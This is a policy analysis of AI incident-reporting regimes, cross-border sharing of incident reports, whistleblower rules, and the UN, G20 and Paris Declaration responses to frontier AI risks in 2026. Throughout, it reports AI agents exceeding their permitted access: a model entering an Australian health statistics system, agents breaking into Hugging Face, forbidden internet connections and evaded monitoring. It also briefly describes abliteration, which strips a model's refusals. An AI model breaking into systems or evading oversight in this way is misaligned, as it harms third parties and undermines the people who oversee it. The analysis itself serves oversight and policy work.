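The better way to address companies' fear of punishment is to limit how their reports can be used against them. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, but the Commission can still investigate the facts in the report, and the law firm act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

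Aviation goes further in protecting people who report mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes get no such protection. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder version for AI, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

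The comparison is weak because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would rarely hide which company it was. Protection from penalties is more realistic than anonymity. It would make most sense for near misses, where the authority wants information and there is no victim to compensate. It should not extend to a company that hides an incident, or to one that breaks into someone else's systems through carelessness, even if it reports the break-in promptly.

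It would also help to let a company send a simple notice while it is still containing an incident and explain the causes later, as Arnold and Llerena propose. A company is more likely to be frank about what it does not yet know if it can correct the report without penalty. LawAI would combine its wider definition with a duty to have reasonable detection procedures, so that a company could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

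#### Whistleblowers

Reporting duties fail when a company's managers avoid learning about incidents or never hear of them. According to 高, the AI Office has a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations, and a complaints tool that anyone can use. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about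 the concern.

The Californian protection is too narrow for some of the people most likely to see a problem. An engineer who maintains servers might have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk but still notice that agents have internet access. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, are not employees of the company. The employee who noticed something odd in May 2026 would have had to decide whether a few forbidden connections amounted to a specific and substantial danger. Even OpenAI's leaders did not recognise that danger until July.

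## Sharing incident reports between governments

A company reports an incident to an authority in a place where it does business, but the damage may occur elsewhere. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's prime minister signed the Call three months later. None of the AI incident rules compared above required anyone to tell the Australian government about the incident, though OpenAI may have done so privately.

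### What "shared" could mean

The Call asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and leaves the rest open. At least four arrangements would fit those words:

| Arrangement | What information moves | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | The same facts in the same order, whichever authority the company reports to | Each company's usual regulator | Whatever national law requires |
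| Joint database | Whole or edited reports, sorted into agreed categories | All participating authorities | Days to months |
| Alert between states | A few facts: what happened, which systems are at risk, what to do now | Governments whose countries could suffer harm | Hours |
| Public summary | Causes and lessons, without sensitive details | Everyone | Months to a year |

A common form helps when two authorities want to compare the reports they have received. It would not have helped Australia in June, because OpenAI did not have to report to it at all. In a proposal for an American reporting hub, the Federation of American Scientists recommends a form with room for as much information as possible but few required fields, so that companies worry less about leaks and spend less time filling it in. The federation also wants each report to record whether the incident involved deliberate misuse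 of the model.

Australian officials could have looked up the incident in a joint database if another authority had entered it. But a database is better for finding patterns, such as the same weakness in three companies' test environments. An alert would have been more useful to Australia, because officials could have checked their logs before the system overwrote them. A public summary would have come too late for that, though it could still have helped other developers avoid the same mistake.

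The Call's wording slightly favours publishing incident reports, since the Finnish President's text lists shared reporting as a way to "strengthen transparency". But the Call asks this of governments and regional organisations, which suggests an exchange among authorities. A government could do both by alerting other authorities in the first hours and publishing a summary once investigators know the cause.

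### What the law lets authorities pass on

Under the EU AI Act as it stands, the Commission could share an incident report with Canada or Singapore once it had a suitable agreement with them. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, but it lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to regulators outside the EU, where necessary, under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It also preserves the authorities' freedom to exchange information and issue warnings across borders.

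California's SB 53 lists who may receive incident reports, and foreign governments are not on the list, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York may not be on it either, because "appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so an Australian official could not get them that way.

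Other governments can give California information about incidents more easily than they can get it from California. California's law requires a way for developers and members of the public to report an incident, according to the text from the law firm Sidley. An Australian official could presumably use it, but might never learn what the developer had told the state about the same incident.

Both California and New York let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state has accepted the federal rule as equivalent. New York also requires a developer that does this to send the state a copy of each incident report it files under the federal rule. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the provision. This requirement is useful because the company shares the report itself, so no official has to decide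 whether to release the company's secrets.

Foreign governments could use the same method. A reporting form could include a box that the company ticks to let the regulator pass the report to named authorities abroad. A company can waive protection for its own trade secrets, and one whose model has just entered a foreign government's computers has good reason to look cooperative. But companies would tick the box less often for incidents that nobody else had noticed.

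### Secrets, and disagreements about what counts

A company's consent does not permit officials to share a government's secrets. If an intelligence agency discovered the incident, an alert might reveal how the agency did so. The American threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified, so an American official would need permission to tell Australia that a model had crossed it.

Sharing can also do harm. If a model broke into hospitals through an unknown flaw in their software, every government would need to warn its hospitals, but a full description of the flaw would also tell each recipient how to break into hospitals elsewhere. Computer security teams handle this by withholding the technical details until a fix is available, and by labelling each warning with a colour that shows how far the recipient may pass it on. Red means it is only for the people addressed, and clear means it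 can be shared with anyone. AI authorities could adopt these labels now, although they work only if recipients respect them.

Sharing reports with more recipients also makes companies more cautious. A developer may trust the AI Office with an account of its mistakes but still worry about twenty foreign ministries reading it, some of which want to build up a competitor at home. Each report could therefore have two versions, a full one for authorities that can investigate and a short one for everyone else.

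Differing definitions are a deeper problem because they determine whether there is a report to share. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If the two authorities had run a joint database in July, it might have listed the worst-documented failure of control that year only as a European incident, although the company responsible was Californian. Comparing the number of entries from each authority could then have wrongly suggested that Europe had the more dangerous models.

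### What existed by December 2026

The OECD's reporting framework of February 2025 is the closest thing to a common form. It covers all kinds of AI and lists 29 items of information about an incident, of which only seven are compulsory. No government has to use it. It would also need extra questions for frontier models, such as whether the incident occurred in training and whether the model evaded monitoring. The Future Society (2026) describes a closed-door round table in Athens that used the OECD's work as a starting point for discussing the institutions needed to prepare for serious incidents.

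The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which uses software to find and sort news reports worldwide. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project begun in 2020, relies on people to submit and edit reports and has collected well over a thousand incidents. Both are open to everyone and useful for research, but they depend mostly on public information. They could list the break-in at Hugging Face only after somebody had announced it. Authorities need confidential reports to learn of incidents before they become public.

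Governments had barely begun publishing their own summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's new office will also report annually, according to Government Technology.

#### Sharing among companies

Companies set up an information exchange before governments did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and advances in capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and describes the agreement's scope as narrow, covering only risks to national security and public safety. The exchange is valuable because a rival lab can fix a weakness faster than any ministry. But outsiders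 cannot see how often members use the agreement, and it gives governments no right to the information.

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed a broader plan, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would collect reports of security incidents involving AI, warn the organisations affected, look for common causes and publish recommendations. Members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Customer notices alone would have missed the Australian health service in the June incident, because it was not OpenAI's customer. The plan to warn affected organisations would cover it better.

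#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The only alert system that two major AI powers have agreed on is between the United States and China, and it includes neither Europe nor the other signatories. On the day the leaders published the Call, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By 26 September both governments had announced that they would set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". This is probably just a difference in vocabulary, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that no existing model was covered.

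In remarks released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China alert channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

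That danger is real, and it is the best argument for the channel. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Routine messages about minor incidents would help build that habit and show whether the other side responds.

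The American government would also have to know about an incident before it could send an alert. No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents, and California normally gives them 15 days. Chinese companies have at most four hours to report a sufficiently serious network incident. The Chinese government may therefore be able to send an alert on the day of an incident, while the American government would depend on the company to report it voluntarily.

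### Singapore's proposal

On 28 October, leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission met online to follow up on the Call, in a meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on incident categories and what to record, then find a secure way to exchange reports. Small groups of countries from different regions would take the lead, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

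Wong's best idea is to collect reports, including reports of near misses, from governments, businesses and others who use AI. This avoids most of the legal barriers. A ministry that has had an AI failure can describe it to a foreign ministry without asking the developer or breaching Article 78, because the information is its own. If Australia knew about the June incident, it could have circulated its own account.

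But victims and users see only part of what happened. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, so GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Users also could not report a model that misbehaved entirely inside a laboratory.

The pilot would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial secrets. Finland and Norway promised further expert talks but set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

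### What nuclear power and aviation can teach

Wong compared his pilot to aviation, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) points to aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems with information. The nuclear reporting system is for urgent warnings, while the aviation system is mainly for learning from accidents.

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires the government responsible to notify affected states "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The government can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy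 Agency (IAEA). The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Details such as the likely cause and expected spread follow as they become available. Governments also name contact points staffed around the clock.

Much of this would suit AI. Governments could adopt a short first notice, later updates and permanent contact points without agreeing on how to test a model or what makes one safe. The border rule would also avoid an argument about how severe an incident must be. Governments could promise to alert one another whenever a model developed in one country enters a computer system in another without permission. That rule would have covered the Medicare incident, even though hardly any of the harms in existing definitions had occurred.

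But neighbouring countries can measure radiation that the wind carries to them. An AI agent can reach any country in seconds, and a government may have no independent way to check an alert or notice that no alert was sent. The convention also works best against concealment, because a duty to notify can't help if a company hasn't noticed the incident. The Soviet authorities knew that their reactor had exploded, whereas OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own models to the attack on Hugging Face.

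Aviation has a good way of deciding who should investigate. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the airline's home country. Each can send a representative to the investigation, which aims to prevent accidents and leaves blame to other proceedings. If the same rules applied to the Medicare incident, Australia would lead the investigation, the United States would take part, and OpenAI's engineers would advise. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and wants the lessons shared across the industry, but EU rules don't currently guarantee either.

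Europe's aviation authorities also run a joint database of incident reports. Airlines and other organisations report serious occurrences to their national authority within 72 hours of learning of them, and the authorities enter the reports in the database using common categories. An AI version would be much smaller and therefore cheaper, but companies would be easier to identify.

Aviation investigators aim to publish their final report within a year, which is reasonable for an aircraft that will fly for another two decades. A frontier model may be obsolete by then, so AI investigators would have to publish provisional lessons within weeks and accept that some would be wrong.

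### How far governments are from sharing

Sharing incident reports between governments is probably further from existing practice than anything else the Call asks companies and governments to do now. Leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models, a few let evaluators work inside the company, and ten governments' institutes have tested models together. But by early December 2026, no government had announced that it had passed a developer's incident report to another outside the EU's own structures. An international institution is even further off, but the Call only asks UN members to explore one.

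Closing this gap would take fairly little effort. Building a testing institute takes a country years and scarce experts, but within months a group of governments could name contact points, agree on a one-page notice and practise with an invented incident. The Medicare case would make a good exercise.

Most signatories would have no incident reports to share. The United States, which receives or could demand the most relevant information, did not sign. The Commission is the only signatory that supervises a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents. A confidentiality agreement between the Commission and countries such as Australia, Canada and Singapore would therefore achieve more than a reporting form that all twenty countries accepted.

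## How companies and governments responded

On 23 September 2026, two days after the leaders published the Call, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for several of the same things. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion into his country's health statistics the same day.

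France called the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter for the Council. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and none of the five had signed the Call. France had arranged a briefing rather than a vote.

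### What the speakers asked for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for global security. He asked for ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Verification is harder than testing because a government has to know that a rival has shown it the right model and is not training a stronger one elsewhere.

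Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This condition applies earlier than the Call's, which concerns testing before deployment. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about new threats.

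Altman added that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He presumably meant this as an aim. As a strict requirement, it would end frontier development, since nobody can show that the risk is zero.

OpenAI published its own proposal for international safety standards on the day of the Call, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* (Curi, 2026). *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company wanted the United States to lead the work on technical standards. The Call's sponsors had turned to the UN instead. OpenAI's choice is understandable because the leading developers and much of the expertise are American, but it means relying on a government that opposes global rules.

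Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. None of the reporting laws compared earlier requires this. Traces would help other companies recognise a similar attack, but they could also contain working instructions for one, so they would need editing before wide release.

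Unlike the other executives, Delangue thought the main danger was the imbalance between those who have powerful AI and those who don't. He proposed more open-source AI as the remedy, and he warned against fear-based stories about the technology. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his concern is fair because strict safety rules could leave a few large companies in control of the best systems.

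Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and he went beyond the Call by proposing licences for frontier AI. He argued that companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but have no convincing technical solution. Companies have said they would slow down if competition didn't prevent it, but Bengio said they can slow down anyway.

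OpenAI's conduct partly supports Bengio. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was in the middle of an eleven-day pause in training its most capable models, so a company can stop without waiting for its rivals. But eleven days would set a company back much less than a year would, and Bengio's argument does not show that a company could survive a long pause alone.

No Chinese developer seems to have addressed the Council. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cited a Reuters report that the two companies were expected to speak. But 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, named only Bengio and the three American executives as invited speakers.

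### What the United States, Britain and China said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

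This was settled policy. Seven months earlier, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios had said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In the same speech he recalled Vice President J.D. Vance's effort to move the discussion from safety to opportunity (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

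The US government was setting up an alert channel with Beijing and, at home, asking for early access to the most capable models, so it accepts some sharing of incident reports and some testing. But it objects to an international body with authority over American companies, which makes the last of the Call's demands the hardest for it to support.

British ministers drew the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were admitting that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster. He said Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the same promise in his first UN speech and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. But President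 Trump rejects global rules, and the G20 works by consensus, so Britain will have to accept a much weaker agreement unless the United States changes its position.

China did not sign the Call, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported parts of it. He wanted governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to align their rules and technical standards. He also said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have more influence. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Its account of the speech does not mention independent evaluation or testing before release.

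Fu mainly objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. He argued that they hold back poorer countries and split technical standards, which creates its own security risks. He returned to the subject in the Council on 24 November and warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). He very likely meant American export controls. The Chinese government may see a statement by twenty mostly Western-aligned governments as another small circle, even though its sponsors addressed it to the whole UN.

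China is also promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu invited more countries to join it and described it as the first intergovernmental body for AI. If the Call's signatories want a new institution that includes China, they will have to explain why this one is not enough.

Russia's representative agreed that humans must stay in control but said that each state should decide on its own controls, which would leave common standards with only a small role.

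### The case against new obligations

Less than three weeks before the Call, ministers from all G20 members endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The principles favour innovation, existing sector regulators, and rules that address demonstrated harm.

Kratsios argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as the first of its kind. He is right about most uses of AI. A medicines regulator knows more about the risks of a diagnostic tool than a new AI agency would, and banking regulators already supervise banks that use AI to approve loans. A new agency would take years to recruit experts, many of them from existing regulators, and companies could end up answering to two authorities with different rules.

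Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate actual harm, not theoretical harm. A law based on a wrong guess can do lasting damage because legislators rarely repeal it. Elon Musk pointed to what might be lost through delay, saying that AI could expand the global economy by 20 to 30 per cent. Both men sell into this market, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. If Musk's estimate is even roughly correct, a rule that delayed AI for a year would mean large losses in medicines, wages and public services, and poor countries would be least able to bear them.

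These arguments are weaker for frontier models. A model that can write software, plan an attack and explain chemistry doesn't belong to any one sector, so no existing regulator has the job of testing it before release. A government that waits for a demonstrated catastrophe will act too late. Huang's standard would also allow more regulation than he may have intended. By September, AI agents had broken into a company and a government database, so rules on containment and incident reporting would respond to harm that had already happened.

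The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, made a similar point at the G20 meeting, citing the weaknesses that rogue models had exposed. TechRepublic called the consensus fragile and existing agencies poorly equipped for autonomous systems.

As G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye supported both the Carolina Principles and the Call within a month. The two texts do not quite contradict each other, because existing authorities could require testing and the G20 urged caution only about creating new ones. That caution is harder to reconcile with an international institution that sets standards and verifies compliance. The Call may use the word "explore" for such an institution because these governments could not have signed anything stronger.

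### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a text together for the first time since the September Call. The French presidency called it the Paris Call, and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories name the September Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for their cooperation, along with the Security Council meeting, the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process.

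The nine governments are:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had also signed the Call.
- France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had not.

The nine companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, Italy's Domyn, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, and the British AI-video company Synthesia.

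Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six governments and ten companies the day after the signing. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain may have joined late, but that would not explain why the Dutch list has one fewer company.

The United States, China and the European Commission did not sign, nor did fifteen of the Call's twenty countries, including Germany, Singapore and Kenya. Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer also declined to join. Among the companies, Google's absence matters most because it competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier. Still, the two developers whose models caused the best-known incidents of 2026 both signed, as did Britain, which has the most experienced public testing institute.

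#### The two texts compared

| Demand in the Call | Matching passage in the Paris Declaration | Compared with the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and recognise the need for continuous risk management | More detail, but no promise to publish the protocol itself |
| Mandatory testing before release | Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Covers a model's whole life, but has no specific duty to test before release |
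| Independent evaluation with sufficient access | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Weaker; access is not mentioned |
| Common standards | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared tools and methods | Stronger |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories see value in common categories and timely sharing, including early signs of serious harm | Wider, but cautious |
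| Expertise and evaluation for every region | Existing networks can make methods and results more accessible across regions | Weaker; no promise of training or money |
| A possible international institution | None; signatories will consider whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help | Almost absent |

The commitments are most heavily qualified where companies would have to give outsiders access. Developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate", and the same sentence ends "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore keep doing what it already does. OpenAI's arrangements soon included a pilot in which it could refuse any request from Transluce for more access.

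Another sentence in the declaration is much stricter. In it, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under official oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the qualifier "where appropriate". In a dispute, a regulator would quote this sentence and a company's lawyer would quote the one with that qualifier, but nobody is responsible for deciding which applies.

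The strict sentence also applies only where there are standards to comply with. The United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models, and California is not a national authority, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign this commitment without taking on new obligations at home. It would bind them if a government recognised a standard such as the EU Code, which all three had already signed.

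#### What the Paris text adds

**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers commit to having fail-safe ways to restrict, pause or shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". The incidents of 2026 began in this period, and the Call's word "pre-deployment" leaves unclear whether the Call covers it. The commitment applies to operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover a model that people have downloaded or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's server. OpenAI described its central halt system nine days after signing.

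The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could include test methods, tools and results. With a standard format, readers could have seen at once why three institutes gave the same Llama model three different scores. But the signatories don't define "non-sensitive", and each will presumably decide for itself. A company could classify an embarrassing result as sensitive, and readers of the repository might never know it existed.

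**Rapid alerts.** The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. Companies and governments could share information among themselves and with each other. This information includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which should cover the most important near misses, such as the forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing it and set no deadline.

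The nine governments commit to offering secure, confidential whistleblowing channels to employees and "other relevant stakeholders" who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. This is wider than California's law and could protect an evaluator working inside a company. But because the promise comes from those nine governments, an engineer in San Francisco would still depend mainly on American law.

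Governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The Call does not address liability. Developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests, but they defend the benefits of open-weight models. A restriction on releasing weights was never likely, because the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face.

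The declaration remains open to new signatories, but Nichols notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. It sets no deadlines and no penalties for companies that break their promises. Still, the Call only made requests of companies, and in the declaration they made promises in their own names. A journalist can now ask OpenAI where its evaluation findings are, and a government can ask a company that supported independent evaluation in Paris why it opposes a law requiring it.

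### What the Call's signatories have done since

Norway and Finland, which sponsored the Call, hosted the online leaders' meeting in October at which Singapore proposed its incident-reporting pilot. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the Norwegian government also began work on a new strategy for AI and AI safety and consulted experts, partly to decide how to follow up on the Call. One difficulty the article raises is knowing how much to regulate a technology.

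On 12 November Norway and the United Kingdom signed their statement of intent. The most relevant part of the text published by the Cabinet Office is a plan for the British AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body, to share good practice on testing and evaluation and to exchange knowledge about what advanced models can do. Norway has no seat in the international network of testing institutes, so regular contact with the British testers could help it a good deal. The ministers also want the two countries' initiatives to reinforce each other in international forums.

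The statement doesn't mention the Call, and much of it concerns computing infrastructure, defence and research. The ministers committed only to "explore" this cooperation, subject to available resources, and announced no money for it.

By early December 2026, no signatory was known to have passed a law or approved a budget specifically to carry out the Call. A small budget item in one of twenty countries could have gone unnoticed abroad, and eleven weeks is very little time for a parliament to act. The eight EU members have limited room to write their own rules for frontier models because the EU's AI Act already applies. Of the signatories, the European Commission was enforcing rules most actively, but it had begun that work before von der Leyen signed.
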